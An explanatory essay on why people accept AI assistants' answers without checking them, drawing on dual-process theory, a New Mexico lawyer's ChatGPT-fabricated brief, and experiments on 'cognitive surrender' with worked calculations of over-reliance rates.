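# Over-reliance on AI assistants and dual-process theory: why people accept machine answers without checking them

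## Two kinds of thinking, and what counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance on an AI assistant means accepting an output that is wrong, or handing the assistant a decision it should not make. It happens in medicine, law, programming and private life, often to users who could have noticed the error. Researchers who study it draw much of their psychology from dual-process theory, a family of accounts of human reasoning that goes back to the 1970s. Dual-process theorists distinguish fast, nearly effortless thinking that produces an answer from slower thinking that can examine it, and many hold that the slower thinking often never starts.

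A murder appeal in New Mexico is a clear example of over-reliance. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer, took on the appeal in 2025 and used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reported that he gave the program a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Aarons told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). The court held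 him in contempt and fined him $5,000.

Aarons had the transcript, and searching it for any of the four invented names would probably have exposed the problem in under a minute. He told Reuters that he had not understood how much AI could "hallucinate" facts. But haste or misplaced confidence would have led to the same brief, so we cannot tell from the court record why he did not check.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. The number of entries in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking grew between 2015 and 2025, and these entries remained a sustained share of the total. The counts depend on what people choose to report, so they are a poor guide to how often over-reliance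 happens. We need experiments to study how often it happens and what causes it.

### The bat and the ball

The standard illustration of dual-process theory is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

For most people the answer "10 cents" comes to mind at once. It is wrong. Call the price of the ball *x*. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together cost

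*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. Had the ball cost ten cents, the bat would have cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick first discussed the problem in 2002. The forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes their explanation for why people answer ten cents: $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and ten cents is about the right size for an answer. Splitting the sum this way is an example of System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic and needs little working memory, the limited store in which people briefly hold and manipulate information. Writing down the equation, or checking whether ten cents gives the right total, requires System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate, relies on working memory, and can consider alternatives.

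The problem is useful because the answer is so easy to check. Most adults who answer ten cents can add $1.10 and $0.10. They get it wrong because they do not do the addition, since their answer does not seem to need checking.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, later included the problem in a new three-item test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, to measure how able or inclined a person is to stop and think before giving "the first response that comes to mind". Each item has a tempting wrong answer. Scores predicted people's choices in standard tests of decision theory, such as choosing between gambles, and the relation was strong in some of these tests.

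A low score on the Cognitive Reflection Test can result from weak arithmetic as well as a failure to reflect, because a person who suspects the tempting answer is wrong still needs some numerical skill to find the right one. The test does at least record what people do when a tempting answer is in front of them. Need for cognition, a trait that also appears often in research on AI use, is measured by questionnaires about how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. People who report enjoying such thinking may still give the tempting wrong answer on the reflection test.

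### How a default answer survives

Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two kinds of thinking fit together. The default-interventionist model is the most directly relevant to AI advice. In this model, System 1 supplies a default answer that stands unless System 2 steps in. Jonathan Evans coined the term in 2007, and Evans and Stanovich defended the model most carefully in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013).

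1. A problem triggers System 1, which supplies an answer. The person does not decide to let this happen. Once the trigger is there the process runs, and the sight of "$1.10" and "$1" is enough to yield ten cents.
2. The answer comes with a feeling of rightness, an immediate sense that it is correct. People who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often. They do so even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.
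3. System 2 steps in, or it does not. Evans and Stanovich expect intervention only when difficulty, novelty and motivation together command working memory. People also differ in how inclined they are to check an intuition before accepting it. Without intervention, the default becomes the final answer.
4. If System 2 does step in, the person still has to hold the default back and work out something better. That takes ability as well as willingness, and the effort can go astray: people may spend it finding reasons for the answer they already had, as participants in Peter Wason's reasoning experiments did.

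An error can therefore get through if the person never doubts the default answer, doubts it but decides that checking is not worth the effort, or checks it but fails to correct the error. The result is the same in each case, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The main rival within the dual-process family is Steven Sloman's 1996 parallel model, in which both kinds of thinking work on the problem from the start and the person resolves any conflict between their results. Evans and Stanovich object that System 1 is usually much quicker, so "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse" before a conflict can arise. They also think working memory is too scarce to spend on every judgement, so most behaviour has to rely on defaults. This seems right for everyday life, since nobody could examine every answer that comes to mind. It implies that leaving an answer unexamined is normal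 and needs no special explanation, but stopping to check one does.

The default in this model comes from the person's own mind. An AI answer comes from outside, and the person has to read it before accepting it. Applying the model to AI advice therefore also requires assuming that a received answer can take the place of an intuition.

### What defines each kind of thinking

Popular accounts describe System 1 as fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and System 2 as slow, conscious, rule-governed and correct. Evans and Stanovich regard most of these traits as correlates, which often accompany one kind of thinking but do not define it. They count very few features as defining. System 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run when triggered and make minimal demands on working memory. System 2 requires working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability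 to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs and reason about it.

The bat-and-ball problem illustrates decoupling. To test "10 cents", a person has to treat it as a supposition and work out what the bat would cost if the ball cost ten cents. Aarons could have done the same by supposing that the police officer never testified and asking where in the transcript that would show.

The evidence that working memory plays this role comes partly from experiments that limit its use. In a set of studies from 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether the conclusion of an argument followed from its premises. One argument ran: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71% accepted the argument as valid. Only 56% accepted a valid argument whose conclusion, that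 some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, was hard to believe. When later experimenters set a short deadline or gave people a second task that occupied working memory, logical accuracy fell and believability influenced answers more. This shift towards answers that matched people's beliefs is what one would expect if those answers were the default. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing.

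Of the features associated with the two kinds of thinking, speed is the most likely to mislead. People can do System 2 thinking quickly and casually, and Evans lists the belief that fast processing must be System 1 as one of the fallacies about dual-process theory. Studies of AI use often record how long a person looked at the advice, but this is weak evidence of checking. One user may spend five minutes reading a long answer without considering that it could be wrong, while another may compare it with a single known fact and reject it in a few seconds.

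Evans and Stanovich just as firmly reject the idea that System 1 is always wrong and System 2 always right, which they call perhaps the most persistent fallacy about dual-process theory. Fast answers are mostly good in a benign environment, where people have practised responding to useful cues until they do so automatically, and nobody exploits those automatic responses. An environment is hostile when it lacks such cues, or when other people arrange the cues for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Deliberate reasoning can also produce biases of its own.

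When an assistant is nearly always right about some kind of question and its errors do little harm, accepting its answers without much thought may be the best policy available, so not every quick acceptance is a lapse. Quick acceptance becomes a problem when people are responding to cues, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, that have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

The theory's history explains some of its loose vocabulary. Wason and Evans published an early version in 1975, based on Wason's work on reasoning. Similar distinctions developed separately in the psychology of learning and in social psychology. In 1999 Keith Stanovich gathered about a dozen of these theories into one table under the neutral headings System 1 and System 2, and by 2004 his list had grown to 23. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the labels in 2011. By then both Evans and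 Stanovich had dropped them because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, when there are many different automatic processes. They returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. The System labels are still the familiar ones in AI research, and they are harmless as long as they refer to kinds of process, not parts of the brain. Critics have raised more serious objections to the division itself.

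### Over-reliance as something people do

Dual-process theory describes mental processes, whereas over-reliance is a behaviour that can be identified without knowing its cause. Ibrahim and colleagues give the usual definition, which covers both adopting a system's output when it is wrong and delegating to a system when one should not. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects correct output that would have improved the decision. Writers on automation were calling these two failures misuse and disuse as early as 1997.

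Automation bias and cognitive offloading overlap with over-reliance but differ from it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid in place of other available information. It leads people to act on the aid's errors and to miss what the aid misses. For example, a pharmacist who overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared has shown automation bias, even though there was no wrong recommendation to accept. Cognitive offloading means handing a task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. An accountant is offloading when they leave the addition to a spreadsheet but decide which figures belong in it and notice when a total looks absurd. Researchers sometimes name offloading as a cause of over-reliance, and it can become one if the person loses control of the reasoning, but offloading itself is an ordinary and sensible use of tools.

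Researchers mostly measure over-reliance with a two-step test. The participant answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Max Schemmer and colleagues set out a scheme for scoring the results in 2023, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used it in a study of 46 people diagnosing fictitious patients. The scheme's four outcomes cover only cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, or the reverse.

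To see how the scoring works, suppose an insurance assessor judges 100 claims as genuine or fraudulent. Alone, the assessor gets 70 right and the AI gets 80 right. They agree on 70 claims (both right on 60, both wrong on 10) and disagree on the other 30.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4 |
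| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance (Schemmer's "incorrect self-reliance") | 5 |
| Right | Right | Right | None: reliance unknown | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None: reliance unknown | 10 |

On ten claims the assessor began with the right answer and met wrong advice, and on four of these the assessor gave way. The over-reliance rate is

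4 / (4 + 6) = 40%.

On 20 claims the assessor began with a wrong answer and met right advice, and on five of these held out against it. The under-reliance rate is

5 / (5 + 15) = 25%.

Schemmer's measures are the complements of these rates. Relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 0.6, and relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. A perfect user would score 1 on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on relative AI reliance but 0 on relative self-reliance, so both measures are needed.

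Accuracy alone would not show most of this. The assessor finishes with 60 + 6 + 15 = 81 correct claims, up from 70 and one more than the AI alone. An assessor who could tell good advice from bad in every disagreement would have reached 90. The over-reliance rate is also based on only ten claims, so one changed decision would move it by ten percentage points. The more accurate the AI, the fewer such cases a study will contain, unless the experimenters plant errors on purpose.

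The 70 claims on which the assessor and the AI agreed do not count towards either rate, because the assessor's final answer matches both the AI's advice and what the assessor already thought. Nobody can tell from that answer whether the assessor relied on the AI or merely agreed with it. On the ten claims that both got wrong, seeing the AI agree may still have stopped the assessor from thinking again, but a test that measures only changed answers cannot detect that.

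Some researchers include these cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used Schemmer's approach, and ten used an older definition that counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. The remaining two sorted outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Under the older definition, the assessor received wrong advice 20 times and gave a wrong final answer 14 times, so the over-reliance rate is 70% instead of 40%. Under-reliance falls from 25% to about 6% (5 out of 80), even though the assessor's decisions are the same. An over-reliance figure therefore means little unless readers know which cases the researchers counted, and comparing percentages across studies is risky.

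The two-step test makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which chatbot users seldom do. Aarons had no summary of his own for ChatGPT to displace, so his case fits none of the four outcomes, although it plainly meets the general definition of over-reliance. Having to think first probably makes people more resistant to bad advice, in which case the test understates over-reliance in daily use. Twenty of the 22 experiments still used the test, because without a first answer researchers cannot tell whether someone changed their mind. Scoring also requires a correct answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many questions people ask language models, such as those about careers or relationships, do not have one.

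Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI, but the answers are a poor substitute for observing what people decide. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the relation between them is not linear, because people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. People who trust an AI highly may still judge well when to overrule it. But trust can also grow simply because the AI keeps agreeing with the user, and Raees and Papangelis warn that a high rating of this kind does not show whether the reliance was appropriate. Someone who has little trust in a tool but has a deadline in an hour may paste in its answer unread, and a trust questionnaire alone would not reveal that reliance.

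## How an AI answer takes the place of one's own first answer

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) predates today's AI assistants, but it contains most of what is needed to explain how their answers can replace a person's intuition.

Part of the explanation is attribute substitution, which Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. People who say that the ball costs ten cents, for instance, have subtracted $1 from $1.10. With an AI answer, the hard question is "is this right?", and settling it may take an hour of reading or knowledge that the user lacks. A much easier question is "does this sound right?", which a user can answer in seconds from the tone of the text and the absence of anything odd. The summary that ChatGPT wrote for Stephen Aarons presumably sounded just like a summary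 of a murder trial.

Kahneman also held that people judge by the information at hand and make little allowance for what is missing, a tendency he called "what you see is all there is". In a 1996 experiment that he cites, Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky described legal disputes to students and gave some of them only one side's arguments. These students knew they had only one side, yet they predicted the jury's verdict more confidently than students who had both. Users of an AI assistant are in much the same position, because the assistant usually gives them one answer and the reasons in its favour.

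Kahneman thought that System 2 mostly endorses whatever answer is already there. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which looks at students who use AI, says that in his view people avoid the effort of System 2 whenever System 1 offers a plausible solution. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), the Wharton researcher Gideon Nave gave the example of multiplying 1,347 by 12, which most people would probably do for $100 but many would not bother to do without the money. *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* argues that people sometimes keep an intuitive judgement even after recognising that it is wrong.

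These ideas make it unsurprising that people accept AI answers, but they do not prove that acceptance happens this way. Someone may accept a well-written wrong answer because it sounds right, without asking the harder question of whether it is correct. But someone may also accept it after reasoning that the assistant has been right nine times out of ten, which does not involve swapping one question for another. An observer who sees only that the person accepted the answer cannot tell which happened.

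### Whether understanding a statement includes believing it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a stronger claim than Kahneman, arguing that people cannot understand a statement without briefly believing it. If so, people would believe an AI answer before they could doubt it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced the idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people understand a statement before accepting or rejecting it.

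One analogy compares the mind to a library. If the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, a new book without a tag is plainly unsorted. If only fiction gets a tag, a new novel looks like non-fiction until somebody reads it. Given enough time, the librarian sorts every book correctly under either system, so an experimenter has to interrupt the sorting to tell the two systems apart.

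Gilbert and his colleagues showed 35 students 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" and told them the unfamiliar words were Hopi. The words were made up, so the students couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and on most trials the word "true" or "false" followed after a pause. Sometimes a tone then sounded within a second, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students classified each statement as true, false, one they had received no information about, or one they had never seen.

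The interruption did not harm students' memory for true statements, which they identified correctly 55% of the time without the tone and 58% with it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. Students also misremembered false statements as true more often after an interruption (33% versus 21%), but they did not misremember true statements as false more often. A habit of guessing "true" when unsure does not seem to explain this pattern, because students guessed "false" more often than "true" for words they had never seen.

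This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about all understanding, because each student saw only two interrupted false statements and the rise from 21% to 33% fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But in another experiment in the same paper, merely understanding a false statement made people more likely to consider it true later. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and two colleagues had participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student. Some participants did a second task at the same time or read under time pressure, and either one made them believe the false information when they recommended a sentence for the defendant or said how much they liked the student.

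Later researchers disputed the general claim. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov argued in 2005 that the nonsense statements were a special case, because learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a person almost nothing. They found no such bias towards "true" with statements that are informative when false. Tobias Richter and two colleagues reported in 2009 that people with relevant background knowledge rejected false statements quickly, even under cognitive load. In 2015 Chris Street and Daniel Richardson found that people's early bias towards believing faded when they could say they were unsure instead of having to choose between true and false.

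Both sets of results fit the claim that people tend to go along with a statement when they lack the knowledge to reject it and have no time or attention to spare. The claim that people believe everything they understand seems too strong. AI users are still vulnerable because they mostly ask about things they do not know and, unlike Gilbert's students, have no experimenter to tell them which statements are false. But they can normally take as long as they like to reconsider an answer, so a moment of automatic belief can explain over-reliance only if they never reconsider.

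### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when an assistant gives them a wrong answer they could check. They call the result cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They also propose that AI is a third system of thought. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials from three main experiments and a small online replication.

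Every participant typed answers to seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and reworded to make them less familiar. When the assistant was available, it appeared in a chat window beside the problem, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could use it as much or as little as they wanted, and Shaw told The Capitol Forum that they could chat with it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards. But if they asked about the problem in front of them, hidden instructions, chosen at random, made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation.

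For Study 1, Shaw and Nave recruited 359 people at a university laboratory. They gave 238 of them the assistant and had the other 121 work alone.

| Study 1 | No AI | AI correct | AI faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which participants consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its advice after consulting | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers, all trials | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

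Participants with the assistant did much better than the unaided group when the assistant was right and clearly worse when it was wrong. They were also more confident, at 77.0% on average against 65.3% in the unaided group. Participants who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Some of that extra confidence was warranted. About half of the assistant's answers were correct, so participants who had it got roughly 51% of the problems right overall, about 5 points more than people working alone. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy.

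The result that travelled furthest was the 79.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, told readers that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Shaw himself put it at "over 80%" in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, although he made clear that he meant people who had consulted the assistant. That condition matters. Participants consulted it on just over half of the faulty trials, so they followed faulty advice on

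0.528 × 0.798 = 42%

of all faulty trials. Accuracy fell by much less than that, from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 points.

### How many right answers the AI displaced

The gap between 42% and 14.3 points arises because Shaw and Nave's faulty answer was the intuitive wrong answer, which many people give without any help. The unaided group got 54.2% of the problems wrong. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) puts the share of people who give the intuitive answer unaided at 55% on a different set of 150 such questions. A participant who was going to write "10 cents" and then read "10 cents" in the chat window counts as following faulty advice, even though the AI did not replace a better answer and at most removed a chance to think again.

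The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the AI did real damage.

1. When the AI was correct, participants who consulted it and followed it supplied 0.544 × 0.927 = 50.4 points of the 71.0% accuracy. The other 20.6 points came from the 45.6% of trials on which nobody consulted it. On those trials, then, people were right about 45% of the time (20.6 / 45.6).
2. That is almost the same as the unaided group's 45.8%. The questions on which people sought help were therefore no harder for them, on average, than the rest. Without the AI they would have got about 46% of those questions right too.
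3. In 100 faulty consultations, then, about 46 people would have been right alone and 54 wrong. About 80 ended up with the AI's wrong answer. If all 54 who would have been wrong anyway are among them, the AI turned the other 26 from right to wrong.
4. Spread over all faulty trials, this gives a loss of 0.528 × 26 = 13.7 points, close to the 14.3 that Shaw and Nave observed.

The same arithmetic works for correct advice.

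| Estimates per 100 consultations | AI faulty | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been right alone | 46 | 46 |
| Would have been wrong alone | 54 | 54 |
| Followed the AI | 80 | 93 |
| Answers the AI changed | 26, right to wrong | 47, wrong to right |
| Share of those it could have changed | 57% | 87% |

These numbers are approximate. Each average has a sampling error of one or two points. The estimate also assumes that an assistant has no effect unless it is consulted, that faulty advice never prompted anyone to find the right answer, and that nobody capable of the right answer rejected correct advice.

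By this estimate, about two-thirds of the "surrenders" to faulty advice would have been errors anyway. Among people who could have solved the problem, a little over half gave the AI's wrong answer. This second figure is the closest to over-reliance in Max Schemmer's scoring scheme, and it is still high for arithmetic that takes a few seconds to check. People also accepted correct advice more readily than faulty advice. They may have done some checking, or those who could solve the problem may have been harder to persuade.

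Step 2 partly answers another objection, that people chose when to consult the AI. If they had asked only about problems they could not solve, following the advice would have done them little harm, but on average they did not limit their questions to those problems. However, the people who consulted the AI most differed from the rest. In Study 1, participants who trusted AI more used it more, and each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following faulty advice by about 3.5. Each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute test, cut those odds to about a quarter. People with a high need for cognition consulted the AI less, but there was no clear evidence that they followed it less once they had consulted it.

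Shaw and Nave report that the more a participant used the assistant, the more closely their accuracy tracked the quality of its advice, and they describe this as a dose–response relationship. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, whereas in a drug trial the experimenter sets the dose. Heavy and light users may therefore have differed in other ways that affected their accuracy, which makes comparing them unreliable. The comparison between correct and faulty advice doesn't have this problem, because chance decided which kind each person got.

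### Advice that nobody asked for

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided both problems. They ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the language model they used almost always got them wrong. The questions were not designed around a tempting wrong answer, as those in reflection tests are. Participants could always decline to answer.

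In the first four experiments people chose whether to ask the AI, but in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically. Without AI, and with no money at stake, participants answered 27% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 35%. When they saw the AI's faulty answers, they got 7% right and declined 1%, a net loss of nearly three-quarters of the correct answers they would have given by themselves. When participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they still got 14% right with the advice, compared with 27% without it.

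The displacement was therefore larger than in Shaw and Nave's experiment, and people's choice to consult the computer cannot explain it. But film trivia is a different kind of task, because people cannot work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning, the way they can work out that the ball does not cost ten cents. Since they cannot test the answer from the question alone, they may reasonably guess that a computer is more reliable than their own vague memory.

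On about a third of the film questions in the experiments, people had no answer that they were willing to give, and the AI supplied one. This differs from the bat-and-ball problem, to which nearly everyone has a first answer. The default-interventionist model needs little adjustment for such cases, because the AI's answer is the only candidate and people keep it unless something prompts them to reconsider. Confidence rose here too. In Study 2, which offered the advice on request, participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average when no money was at stake, and those who could ask for advice rated theirs at 75.9. Accuracy, however, was 28% without AI and 10% with it.

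### A time limit

If people accept AI answers because they don't engage System 2, anything that hinders System 2 should make them accept more of those answers. Shaw and Nave tested this in their Study 2. They gave 485 participants access to the assistant on every problem except one, which served as a baseline. About half of the participants had a 30-second countdown on each problem.

The time limit reduced accuracy on the problem without AI, as time limits usually do. With unlimited time, 46.9% of participants answered correctly, compared with 32.6% under the limit. The limit did not clearly make people more likely to follow faulty advice. Participants under time pressure followed it on 72.3% of the trials on which they consulted the AI, and participants with unlimited time on 74.6%. Those under time pressure also consulted the AI slightly less often, on 49.9% of trials compared with 53.9%.

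Thirty seconds may have been too short to read a problem, ask a chatbot and enter its answer. Participants under the limit also followed correct advice less often (67.4% against 80.3%), and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong. If some people ran out of time before they could enter the AI's answer, the experiment would understate how willing they were to accept it. That would make the result consistent with the theory, but the reported figures do not establish that this happened.

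Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis appears to show the increase that Study 2 lacks. It covers all the trials on which participants consulted the AI and the AI was wrong. Across all the experiments, participants gave the AI's answer on 73.2% of these trials (surrender), rejected it and answered correctly on 19.7% (cognitive offloading), and rejected it but still answered incorrectly on 7.1% (failed override). Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 9.88.

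But this kind of odds ratio can rise because surrender increases or because offloading decreases. Under time pressure, offloading fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, and failed overrides rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. Surrender made up the remaining 80.0%, an increase of only about 4 points. Most of the change was among people who rejected the AI's answer and then could not find the right one in time. Shaw and Nave also do not reconcile the 80.0% with the 72.3% in Study 2. The claim that time pressure makes people surrender more is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

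### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave offered 238 of 450 online participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

Participants with pay and feedback rejected faulty advice on 42.3% of the trials on which they consulted the AI, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They may have checked more, or they may have learned from the feedback that the assistant was often wrong and trusted it less in general. General distrust should have made them reject correct advice more often too, but they followed it slightly more often than the control group (92.2% against 87.6%). They had become better at telling good answers from bad, which is hard to do without examining them.

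This result supports the dual-process account better than the time-limit result does. On the problem without AI, 64.2% of the motivated group answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of the control group. Evidently, many people who give the intuitive answer can do better when they have a reason to. Pay and feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

Motivation did not remove the harm. Participants in the motivated group still followed faulty advice on more than half of the trials on which they asked for it. Measured against what they could do alone, they even lost more than the control group:

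- With pay and feedback, accuracy was 64.2% without AI and 45.5% when the AI was faulty, a loss of 18.7 points.
- Without them, accuracy was 42.4% without AI and 30.7% when the AI was faulty, a loss of 11.7 points.

The motivated participants resisted the AI more often, but they also had more correct answers of their own that the AI could replace. A programme that trains people to reason better could have the same problem if it doesn't also change how they use AI.

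Confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy in Study 3 either. Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after each problem, before any feedback. Average confidence was 82.2% on problems with the assistant available and 77.5% on the problem without it, and it was about the same whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. Within these trials, people were still somewhat more likely to be correct when they felt surer.

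### What the word "surrender" can bear

All of these figures come from comparing participants' final answers with the AI's. Shaw and Nave define surrender by how a person thinks, or fails to think, but they measure it by the outcome. A participant who works on a problem for two minutes, arrives at the tempting wrong answer and then gets the same answer from the assistant is counted as surrendering. Another who remembers the puzzle from school and dismisses the AI's answer at a glance is counted as cognitive offloading, even though the assistant gave no help.

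Accepting answers quickly can also be sensible when a tool is usually right, and participants had no warning that this one would be wrong half the time. The experiments show that people do worse with a faulty assistant than with none, on problems that many of them could have solved alone. Different evidence would be needed to tell whether they skipped the thinking or thought about the problem and then deferred to the assistant.

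In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded what people believed before they saw any advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and answered again. When nobody told them whether their answers were correct, a model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that always argued for the right answer.

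Here the AI's position replaced an answer that people had already committed to, and it did so about as well for false claims as for true ones. True claims were more persuasive only among participants who had been very confident in their first answer. Some of the first answers were probably little better than guesses, since students in a trial run of the questions got 47% right, no better than chance. The models also argued their case for five minutes rather than just supplying a default answer. When Jones and his colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line statement of the answer, the statement was much less persuasive, so seeing an answer on the screen cannot account for the whole effect.

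## When doubt arises and when it does not

Once an AI answer has become the default, the user keeps it until they start to question it. Evans and Stanovich expect difficulty, novelty and motivation to bring in System 2, but this does not show how a person notices that a particular answer needs checking. Dual-process theorists have found this hard to explain, because if only slow thinking can discover that "10 cents" is the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, a person would already have to be thinking slowly to realize that they need to.

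Wim De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, traces the difficulty to an assumption he calls exclusivity, the idea that fast thinking cannot produce certain answers, typically the logically correct ones. He argues that the evidence does not support this assumption. Without it, fast thinking can produce several answers to the same problem, including the right one, and a conflict between them can trigger doubt.

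### Competing intuitions

In De Neys's model, a problem triggers one or more intuitions of varying strength. If one is much stronger than the others, the person feels little uncertainty and gives that answer. If two are about equally strong, uncertainty rises, and once it passes a threshold the person begins to deliberate. Deliberation can strengthen or weaken either answer, and it continues until uncertainty drops back below the threshold. According to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), earlier "dual process 2.0" models also treated intuitions of similar strength as conflicting.

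A simple formula captures the idea. Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be the strengths of two intuitions on a scale from 0 to 1, and let uncertainty be

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

Suppose a person deliberates whenever their uncertainty, *U*, is above 0.7. When trying to name the capital of Australia, they may feel drawn to Sydney with a strength of 0.8 and to Canberra with a strength of 0.7. *U* is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so they stop to think.

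Suppose someone who knows nothing about Burkina Faso asks an assistant for its capital, and the assistant confidently names Bobo-Dioulasso, the country's second-largest city. If that answer has a strength of 0.9 in the user's mind and no competing answer comes to mind, uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The user accepts the answer without suspecting that it might be wrong.

The table adds a few more cases, all with invented strengths.

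| What the person has in mind | Stronger answer | Rival | Uncertainty | Deliberates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two intuitions of their own, nearly equal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Only a faint guess, before asking the AI | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| A confident AI answer and nothing else | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| A confident AI answer and a vague memory of a different one | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| A confident AI answer and a firm belief in a different one | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
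| A hesitant AI answer and nothing else | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |

The model therefore predicts that users who have no answer of their own get no warning when a confident AI answer is wrong. They were uncertain before they asked, and the answer removes their uncertainty whether or not it is correct. This is worrying because people mostly ask about things they do not know. The model also implies that a vague memory of the right answer may be too weak to help, and that a less confident AI answer should leave users more doubtful.

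De Neys built the model for intuitions that arise in a person's own mind, so applying it to an AI assistant's answer extends it. The model is also hard to refute, because we cannot observe the strength of an intuition directly and can easily choose strengths that fit the result after an experiment. The model also needs a rule for when people give up, since someone whose uncertainty never fell would otherwise think forever. In 2014, Rakefet Ackerman proposed that people settle for less confidence the longer they think about a question, and that they stop altogether after a certain time.

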